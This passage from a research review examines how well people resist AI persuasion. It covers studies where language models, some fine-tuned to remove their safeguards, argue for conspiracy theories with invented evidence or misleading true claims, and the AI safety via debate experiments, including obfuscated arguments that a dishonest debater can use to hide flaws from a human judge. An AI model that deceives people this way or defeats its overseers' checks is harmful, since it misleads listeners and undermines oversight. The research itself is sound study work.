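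This is compatible with Tomaino's finding that people are more persuaded when they think they're talking to an AI. Gallegos's participants read a message and couldn't reply, and AI's advantage disappeared under that condition in Tomaino's experiments too. Tomaino's finding is harder to reconcile with a study of conversations about conspiracy theories. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, an AI's arguments worked whether people thought their partner was a machine or a human expert. The difference may be that people defend a preference about exercise against an equal but listen to anyone they regard as an expert.

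Some evidence also suggests that people are more receptive to an opposing position when they think it comes from an AI (reported by the researcher Zakary Tormala in an account from Stanford University, 2025). Even so, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain rated political outreach as less acceptable when an AI did it. The study did not measure whether the outreach would change their minds.

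The null result for labels can be read as support for the theory, because a listener who responds to the argument itself has little reason to care who wrote it. But Gallegos's participants could not check the facts, and a careful listener in that position should want to know how reliable the source is. The labels gave little information about reliability, since both described the author as an expert. The researchers had also corrected the errors in the messages, so people were no worse off for ignoring the labels.

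Listeners are harder to persuade when a warning gives them a reason for distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the view that most academic economists hold and not to make up evidence. It was less persuasive to people who had first read a short message saying that it was biased against their party. The warning therefore made people resist an argument that would probably have corrected their mistake.

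## Trials that compare arguments for true and false claims

People in Hackenburg's study barely noticed which of an AI's claims were inaccurate, but they were mostly discussing policies, where nobody can prove which side is right. For a more direct test, researchers have persuaders argue for true conclusions with some people and for false ones with others, then compare how far each group moves. The truth advantage is how much further people move towards the true conclusions than towards the false ones.

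Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out two opposite predictions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The first follows from work by Mercier and others suggesting that strong arguments move people more than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so persuaders should do better when arguing for true claims, even if they are free to lie. The second prediction is that invented facts should work as well as real ones, because listeners respond to how well a fact would support the conclusion if it were true and can't check during a conversation whether it is. Invented facts might even work better, since a persuader can make up whatever would be most convincing.

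### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested these predictions in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75. A language model then argued either for or against the theory, typically for five or six minutes in the first three studies. In every study but the third, its instructions allowed it to make up evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the truth.

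The first study used a version of GPT-4o that had been trained to remove its safeguards. Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory started at 55 points on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Removing the safeguards was unnecessary, because the standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and the results were similar.

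| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

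The last three models, which Costello and colleagues used in their fourth study, moved people by an average of about 20 points in each direction. They also wrote at least twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o, which may partly explain the size of these shifts. Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories and Gemini when arguing for the truth, so these models showed no consistent truth advantage either.

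In the first study, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also said they had heard more new information from the model that argued for the theory, and found it more collaborative and no more biased. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found half credible, so this model's arguments matched their suspicions. Many had probably also heard the official account before. The result shows that ratings can badly mislead researchers who use them to decide which arguments are strong, as Hahn had warned.

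Large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory. In the first study, 16 per cent of them moved at least 40 points towards the position argued, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the fourth study.

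Suppose a listener knows that a chatbot is equally likely to be promoting a false theory or debunking one. If it moves her by 40 points or more, there is about a 70 per cent chance (odds of 16 to 7) that it has moved her towards the truth. She can infer almost nothing from a smaller shift.

All the participants began undecided, so the studies don't show whether an AI could persuade a firm sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory. The studies also had no comparison group, although in earlier trials, people who chatted with an AI about something else hardly changed their views.

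### False facts and misleading true ones

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to change people's minds about conspiracy theories, with one feature of the conversations altered at a time. The AI became clearly less persuasive only when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned counterargument. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not make it detectably less persuasive. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference.

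In the conspiracy studies, however, claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini and Grok made false claims about twice as often as Claude but were no more persuasive. Costello and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion is "truth-blind" on the listener's side, because people can't check facts during the conversation.

In the third study, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories (4.6 points instead of 11.9), but stayed about as persuasive when arguing against them. As a result, its arguments against conspiracy theories were more persuasive than its arguments for them by more than 6 points.

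Some of the advantage arose because the model didn't support the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it began to present accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Without them, the average effect would have been nearly 8 points, so they account for a little under half of the drop. The rest came from conversations in which the model argued for the theory but persuaded people less. The researchers had not preregistered this study separately, and they treat its results as exploratory.

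Accurate claims could still mislead. Even in the first two studies, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than the average conversation. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. Checking such a conversation claim by claim might turn up no errors. Barbara would be paltering if she mentioned Steve's trips to New York but not his employer's new office there.

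An instruction to be accurate also doesn't protect against someone who wants to mislead people, since that person can leave it out. But the model could still refuse to mislead them. In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and overall it lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it. Only about 4 per cent of its claims in these conversations were false.

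True claims therefore had a clear advantage both with GPT-5.2 and with the GPT-4o that had to be accurate. In both cases, listeners were safer because the model made fewer misleading arguments, not because they had become better at judging arguments.

### Corrections and public posts

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory that it might have used made-up information. A second AI then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where people had started. In the second study, one participant's belief that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft had risen from 49 to 99, and it fell to 10 after the correction.

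So people had not become attached to their new beliefs, and they responded to good counterarguments. But few people who have been misled get a correction like this one, which came within minutes from a model that had been given the first AI's instructions, along with a warning that the first AI had probably deceived them. Someone who hears the other side a month later, from a source she has no special reason to believe, may not change her mind as easily.

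Participants were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change. In conversations where the models followed the researchers' instructions, arguments against conspiracy theories changed people's posts about three times as much as arguments for them.

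Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with claims they might have to answer for, since spreading falsehoods can damage a person's reputation. Mercier and Sperber would expect this of speakers who know their listeners are vigilant. The posts were only an exercise, and nobody published them. But if people do behave this way, false beliefs picked up from a chatbot may spread less than the chatbot's effect on private opinion suggests.

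### Paid persuaders on quiz questions

Conspiracy theories are hard to compare with their denials, because the two sides differ in much more than truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead used quiz questions with two possible answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions and short-term forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. They chatted either with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant, who earned money for getting them to choose an assigned answer. For each question, the assigned answer was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

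| | Right answers | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 4.7 to 1 |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Nobody argued | 70.2% | 2.4 to 1 |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 1.2 to 1 |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Measured in odds, the two effects were about equal, since Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer in the first case and halved them in the second. The larger drop in points doesn't show that deception is more effective, because people who already get 70 per cent right have more room to get worse than to improve. The human persuaders had smaller effects, also about equal in both directions.

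Whether a study finds a truth advantage can also depend on whether it measures changes in percentage points or as a share of the answers that could have changed. Claude's gain of 12.2 points is about 41 per cent of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its loss of 15.1 points is only about 22 per cent of those that would have been right. As a share, the truth has a considerable advantage, perhaps because people who know the right answer tend to have better grounds for it than people who are wrong.

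In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, deception had a larger effect than truthful persuasion, even when measured in odds. From a baseline of 75.3 per cent, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when DeepSeek argued for the truth and fell by 17.5 points when it argued for falsehoods.

Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human ones and used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often. These words were associated with greater success, and Liu and colleagues think they may explain part of Claude's lead. Persuaders can use such words as easily when arguing for a wrong answer as for a right one.

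### The advantage of being confidently right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the psychologist Cameron Jones and four colleagues report experiments that show more clearly who benefits from the truth. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. Students got only 49 per cent right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

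Across the four experiments, the AI advisers' predicted truth advantage was only about 1 percentage point with people who were 50 per cent confident in their original answer, but about 17 points with people who were 90 per cent confident. More confident people were harder to persuade, especially when their original answer was right. The AI could talk people out of a right answer 82 per cent of the time when they were 50 per cent confident, and 60 per cent of the time when they were 90 per cent confident. For people who had been wrong, the figures were 83 and 77 per cent.

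This fits the argumentative theory fairly well, since a person who is confident and right often knows something that conflicts with a false argument. But this protection is rare, because participants gave only about a fifth of their answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong. People also tend to ask a chatbot about things they aren't sure of.

The advantage seems to depend on people hearing reasons. In the third experiment, some participants received only a hint naming an answer as correct. When they had no feedback on earlier questions, they adopted true and false hints at similar rates (25 and 32 per cent). In conversations, participants adopted 81 per cent of the true answers and 48 per cent of the false ones. But this difference was hardly visible on the first question, so its size is uncertain.

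In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33 per cent when they argued for a false one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that the adviser's answer is as likely to be true as false. If a human adviser persuades her, she can be 66 per cent confident that the answer is true (a likelihood ratio of about 2). If GPT-5 persuades her, she can be only 55 per cent confident (a ratio of 1.2).

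The difference in truth advantage between human and AI advisers is suggestive but was not statistically significant. The researchers had also dropped the six questions on which earlier AI advisers had most often abandoned their assigned answer, which probably removed some of the questions where the truth would have helped most.

Human advisers may have had a larger truth advantage because people are bad at defending what they don't believe. When the advisers argued against their own answer, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time with true answers and 26 per cent with false ones, compared with 56 and 43 per cent when they argued for it. If this explanation is right, listeners are protected partly because liars argue badly, and they would lose that part of their protection when the speaker can argue equally well for anything.

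An AI might argue less well for a false answer because it wouldn't normally give that answer itself. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would normally give the true answer if asked, so Jones and colleagues can't tell whether arguments for true answers had an advantage because the answers were true or because the models were inclined to give them. A model with a mistaken or biased view might argue best for that view.

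Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics or logic were no harder to persuade on questions in those fields, but students who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. In the conspiracy studies, frequent AI users were also harder to persuade than others, while people who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction.

### Learning whom to trust

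A listener who can't judge an argument may still be able to judge the adviser by past results. Jones and colleagues tested this by controlling whether the adviser was right on the first four questions. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

| Adviser and participant's starting confidence | Feedback | Persuaded if adviser had always been right | Had been right half the time | Had always been wrong |
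|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| GPT-5, participant mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Another person, participant mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

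People who got feedback learned to rely less on a consistently wrong adviser. Without feedback, that adviser was about as persuasive as a consistently right one. In the fourth row, the consistently wrong adviser talked 48 per cent of people out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The figure for the consistently right adviser was 38 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

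Even feedback only partly worked. Unsure students who had just watched an adviser get four answers wrong in a row still followed it 61 per cent of the time. They rated it unreliable, but they couldn't tell whether it had made mistakes or was deliberately misleading them. People also trusted the AI before it had shown it was reliable. On the first question of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

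The oddest finding is that people without feedback often resisted false arguments on the first four questions but trusted the adviser as much as ever on the fifth. They apparently doubted particular claims without concluding anything about the adviser. This is a weakness in epistemic vigilance toward speakers. The listeners Mercier and Sperber describe usually know the person they are arguing with and can find out later whether he was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a historical event may not find out for years, if ever.

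People in Liu and colleagues' quiz did become somewhat warier. Their agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, and did not clearly fall when it argued for right ones. Those who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to agree with Claude afterwards (60.5 per cent, against 72.6 for the rest). Liu and colleagues found no such difference among people who had resisted a human persuader, so general stubbornness may not explain it.

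The quiz takers had ten questions and earned money for accuracy, while Jones's students had five and earned nothing extra for correct answers. Either difference could explain why only the quiz takers grew warier. Neither study allowed participants to use outside sources, which people can consult at home.

### Why logic puzzles gave a different result

These results look very different from those of the logic-puzzle experiments, in which 45 per cent of students with a wrong answer switched after reading an argument for the right one, and none switched the other way. The main reason is probably that people can check every step of an argument about a puzzle for themselves, such as whether $1.10 plus ten cents comes to $1.20.

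One of Jones's questions shows how checking affects the persuader. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and people had to say when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine, since it doubles once more after that. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it gave up its position in 54 per cent of conversations, compared with 8 per cent of all conversations in which an AI had to defend a false answer.

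Another question asked people to imagine the Earth reduced to the size of a billiard ball and say which of the two had the smoother surface. An AI arguing for the *true* answer put the height of Mount Everest on such a ball at about 0.15 millimetres, nearly four times the correct height. Few listeners could have spotted the error without looking up figures.

Students who had solved the bat-and-ball problem knew why ten cents was wrong, whereas many of Jones's students had probably guessed the right answer and had nothing to say when the AI disagreed. This would explain why a truth advantage appeared only among confident people.

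Finally, the people who gave false arguments about the puzzles believed them, while the AI systems in the later trials were trying to persuade. Most of these systems could also make up any facts they needed.

If checking is the main reason, people should be better at noticing a bad inference than a false premise. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, with or without an explanation by the older model GPT-3, and people could revise their ratings. About half the labels were wrong.

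Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But a person who already leans towards the right answer has more room to move towards the wrong one, so the larger change doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. The same problem affects the accuracy figures in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

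Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the label would have to be correct if the explanation were true. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that the group had announced a bus tour for an abortion campaign. The headline could still be false even if there had been such a tour.

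The preprint of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that people believed false headlines less when the AI's explanation was invalid. Validity made no significant difference when the AI called a true headline false. The experiment had only 28 headlines, so a few unusual ones could have produced either result. The preprint also covered trivia, and it mislabels one example. It treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

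The validity result therefore modestly supports the idea that people notice faulty inferences. To test the explanation properly, researchers could have one AI argue for a set of false answers, supporting some with sums people can redo and others with facts they can't look up.

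## Experiments in which judges hear strong arguers on both sides

The students in Jones's experiments heard an AI argue for one answer and had to think of the objections themselves. In court, an opposing advocate raises the objections, so the listener only has to recognise a flaw when someone points it out. The argumentative theory predicts that people will be good at this. People did this well when groups discussed logic puzzles, but the members of those groups mostly believed what they said.

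### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to help people assess answers to questions they couldn't answer alone. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems to win.

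In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of objections until it reaches a point she can settle, so she doesn't have to compare everything about the two places. If both systems always choose their best objection, she can tell from that one line how the whole argument would have turned out.

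An example from arithmetic shows how much work this can save. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰), which is too many for the judge to count. The opponent can ask for the count in each half of the range, say which count is wrong, and repeat this with that half. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge has to check only whether that number is prime and whether the counts add up.

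The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds for a given kind of question. They worried that people might simply believe whatever fitted their existing views. They also noted that judges must be able to trust any evidence the systems reveal, since debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden.

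### Flaws that nobody can find

A second advocate helps a listener only if they can expose flaws in the first advocate's argument. Suppose the listener thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely, and the opponent exposes the flaw in an argument for a false claim 80 per cent of the time but never discredits an argument for a true one. The argument is five times as likely to survive if the claim is true as if it is false (1 / 0.2), so if it survives, she can be 83 per cent confident in the claim. If the opponent finds only 5 per cent of flaws, the ratio is 1.05 and her confidence should rise only to about 51 per cent.

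Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution. In the prime number example, the opponent would be sure the total is wrong but unable to tell which half contains the mistake. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such cases are hard to avoid because a calculation that is short for an AI may have far too many steps to write out in a form that a person could judge. Natural ways of checking only part of the calculation run into the same problem.

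The opponent can still tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't tell these cases apart. If she distrusts all long arguments, she will reject true conclusions too. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules for debate meant to reduce the problem, but their work is theoretical. The experiments below mostly used short debates about limited material, where an opponent could usually find the flaw, so they don't resolve this objection.

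### Stories the judge had not read

The early experiments used questions about short stories, mostly science fiction. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the arguers could quote from the story.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found that reading one argument for each answer didn't make people more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added a round of counterarguments. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the story. They did no better with the arguments than without them, but in both conditions they saw the quotations that the writers had picked out as evidence. The experiment therefore tested whether arguments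 help people who already have the evidence.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues kept the story from the judges, who saw only short quotes verified by software. Most of the arguers were student debaters from New York University. In some sessions, two of them defended opposite answers. In others, a single arguer defended a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers also ran both kinds of session with GPT-4 arguing.

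In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second prompt was used to pick the one most likely to persuade. A single advocate could write twice as much as each debater, so that judges had the same amount to read either way.

| Experiment | Arguers | Judges right after hearing both sides | After hearing one side | Without arguments |
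|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Professional writers | 72% | not tested | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The rise from 60 to 88 per cent in the last row exaggerates the effect of debate, because judges who were given no arguments knew nothing about the story. Comparing debate with a single advocate is fairer. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by ten percentage points in that row, and also in the sessions with skilled people.

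The opponent helped mainly by revealing what a lone advocate left out, since an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. Khan and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts in one-sided sessions, the judge had failed to get the advocate to reveal the key evidence. Asking for it often didn't work. If no contrary evidence appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the advocate was hiding it or had none to show.

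Judges in the 2023 study were less accurate with a lone advocate than with two debaters, even though the lone advocates quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together. The difference came from who chose the quotes. Yudkowsky's diamond salesman likewise chooses which evidence the buyer hears, and an informed rival would largely solve that problem.

### More persuasive arguers

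If judges followed the more skilful speaker, better arguers would mislead them more. In the 2023 study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people lowered accuracy from 80 to 74 per cent when there was one advocate, and raised it from 78 to 84 per cent when there were two. Both changes could be due to chance. But when arguing alone for a wrong answer, skilled people fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.

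Khan and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, though mostly with AI models as judges. They made the advocates more persuasive by having them write more drafts in search of a convincing argument. With one advocate, the judges became less accurate, because the extra drafts improved the case for the wrong answer more than for the right one. With two advocates, the judges became more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more. Human judges were also more accurate when stronger models debated, but the stronger and weaker models debated different questions.

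This is better than we would expect from the worked example, where two tireless advocates usually cancelled each other out. Judges in a real debate can also compare the two arguments and see how well each side answers the other.

The result depends heavily on the certified quotes. AI judges were less accurate when debaters could only argue, because it was then easier to lie. They were most accurate when debaters could only quote. Once the evidence was available, argument apparently helped the side with the wrong answer more. Nobody tested this with human judges, but it fits Parrish's finding that arguments added nothing to the quotes.

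### Claims people already have views on

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks". After judging a claim, they questioned either two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides or a single copy arguing for a randomly chosen side, and then judged the claim again.

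With two debaters, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and both groups gained about seven points. With one adviser, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The similar gains in the two groups are evidence against the fear that people hear only what they want to hear, at least for the specific claims researchers have studied.

The one-sided sessions also show a truth advantage. When the adviser contradicted a wrong answer, 75 per cent of people switched to the right one, compared with 51 per cent who switched to the wrong one when it contradicted a right answer.

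Hearing a second side mainly protected people who were already right. Among those who had been right but not very confident, 12 per cent gave up their answer after a debate, compared with 41 per cent after hearing a single adviser. Debate was not clearly better at correcting people who were wrong. Among the most confident of them, 33 per cent changed to the right answer after a debate and 42 per cent after hearing one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes sense, because a debate also includes the best available arguments for the wrong answer.

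*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 participants, who each took part in only one session. The claims were about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

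Debate could have produced part of this large gain just by making people unsure enough to guess, because accuracy started almost nine points below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve. The percentages also imply that only 92 people were in this condition, too few to distinguish 57.6 per cent accuracy from guessing. Pooling them with participants who read a debate before a group discussion gives 61 per cent, which is better evidence that people learned something from the arguments.

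The discussions themselves did not improve accuracy, as 63 per cent of those participants were right before talking and 62 per cent afterwards. Talking helped a great deal in the experiments with logic puzzles, but here everyone had already read a case for each side, so they may have had little to add.

### When both sides have the same facts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway judges when both sides had to keep to the facts of a detective story. One AI accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 judges had not read the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side's later speeches rewritten to be longer, use more jargon, include fallacies, or keep returning to a first impression.

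The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one of six AI judges towards that side and none away from it, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

The result for fallacies is the most relevant to the argumentative theory. If people notice bad inferences, a side that adds fallacies should lose votes. Instead it gained an estimated 7 points, although the margin of error runs from a loss of 4 to a gain of 18. But the researchers left the other side's speeches as they were, so no opponent pointed out the new fallacies. The experiment therefore shows that judges often miss flaws that nobody mentions, but not what would happen if an opponent could reply.

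The judges were right about half the time overall. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed for each, so two of the stories may have been easier. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. They may have read more carefully, or the physical evidence may have been more useful in some stories.

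### Arguing against the AI oneself

People talking with a chatbot often have to argue the other side themselves. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 38 debates in which people chose a subject, preferably one they felt strongly about, and a model opposed them. In 28 debates, the model followed a set of rules for debating, and 11 per cent of participants, or about three people, said they had changed their minds. The figure for ordinary ChatGPT was 3 per cent, but the comparison means little because there were only ten such debates.

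Five professional annotators then read the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were AI systems. They rated 51 per cent of the AI's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31 per cent of the humans'. Yet they named the human as the winner about as often as the AI (39 and 37 per cent) and called the rest draws.

People who knew or suspected that they were dealing with an AI were more critical of its arguments. This seems to contradict Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against an AI. The results may differ because de Wynter and Yuan asked people to debate, often about something they cared about. Tomaino's participants also resisted more when he asked them to persuade their partner. With so few debates, the difference could also be due to chance. De Wynter and Yuan's study also did not show that suspicious people were more critical of weak arguments than of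 strong ones, which they would have to be for suspicion to make them better judges.

### What an opponent cannot supply

An opponent can mention facts that the other side left out and explain why an inference fails, but it can't settle a dispute about facts the listener can't check. If one AI cites a drug trial and the other denies that the trial took place, the listener has only their conflicting claims, and a liar can deny a real trial as easily as invent a fake one. Khan and colleagues warned that without certified quotes, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Outside such experiments, a listener usually has to look up the source herself.

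The two arguers also need to be about equally good. In the AI debates that people judged, both sides usually used the same model. Khan's AI judges rated the debaters on a scale like the one used for chess players. The GPT-4 Turbo debater scored 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater scored −60, which implies that the stronger model would win about 76 per cent of debates if each had the right answer half the time. Even if it won every debate in which it was right, it would have to win 52 per cent of those in which it was wrong to reach that figure. A company with a better model than its critics could have a similar advantage in public arguments.

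None of these studies measured how often people hear both sides when nobody arranges it. The judges were mostly paid participants, and the researchers supplied the opposing case. Taber and Lodge found that people who choose for themselves tend to read their own side's arguments. Someone using a chatbot could hear two equally skilled arguers by asking it to argue the opposite case, but she would have to think of asking just after the first argument had convinced her.

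## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In almost every experiment so far, researchers arranged for people to read or listen to an argument. In ordinary life, people can skip an advertisement, delete a text message or change the subject. Researchers have less control outside the laboratory, but they can see how often arguments reach people.

### Propaganda and election campaigns

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much harder to influence than most of us suppose. He thinks that propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail, and that the ones that seemed to succeed usually repeated what people already believed or wanted to hear. Economists who compared parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception found that even Nazi broadcasts, which many people regard as the model of mass persuasion, increased hostility to Jews mainly where antisemitism already had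 a long history. The broadcasts seem to have backfired in places without that history.

In a 2018 study, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments, in which American campaigns randomly chose which voters to contact, with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Campaigns could persuade people months ahead, but the effect faded before the vote. They did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

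These results are good evidence that people don't believe whatever a campaign tells them, but much weaker evidence that people judge arguments well, because a voter who throws away every leaflet unread also brings the average effect closer to zero. To see whether people accept good arguments outside experiments, we need a setting where good arguments are common.

### How scientists change their minds

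Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, draw evidence from science. They don't claim that scientists are less biased than other people. In one study of laboratories, scientists blamed a technical problem nearly 90 per cent of the time when results contradicted their expectations. The chemist Linus Pauling, who believed that vitamin C helped cancer patients, published criteria for a sound cancer trial. The only trial that didn't meet them was a recent one that had found no benefit from vitamin C.

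Colleagues often correct such biases. In the laboratory meetings that the psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed, junior scientists dropped hasty explanations when others objected. Senior scientists tended to start with better explanations, presumably because they had learned what their colleagues would say. Isaac Newton argued rigorously in the *Principia*, which he knew other scholars would examine, but filled his private notes on alchemy with vague allegories.

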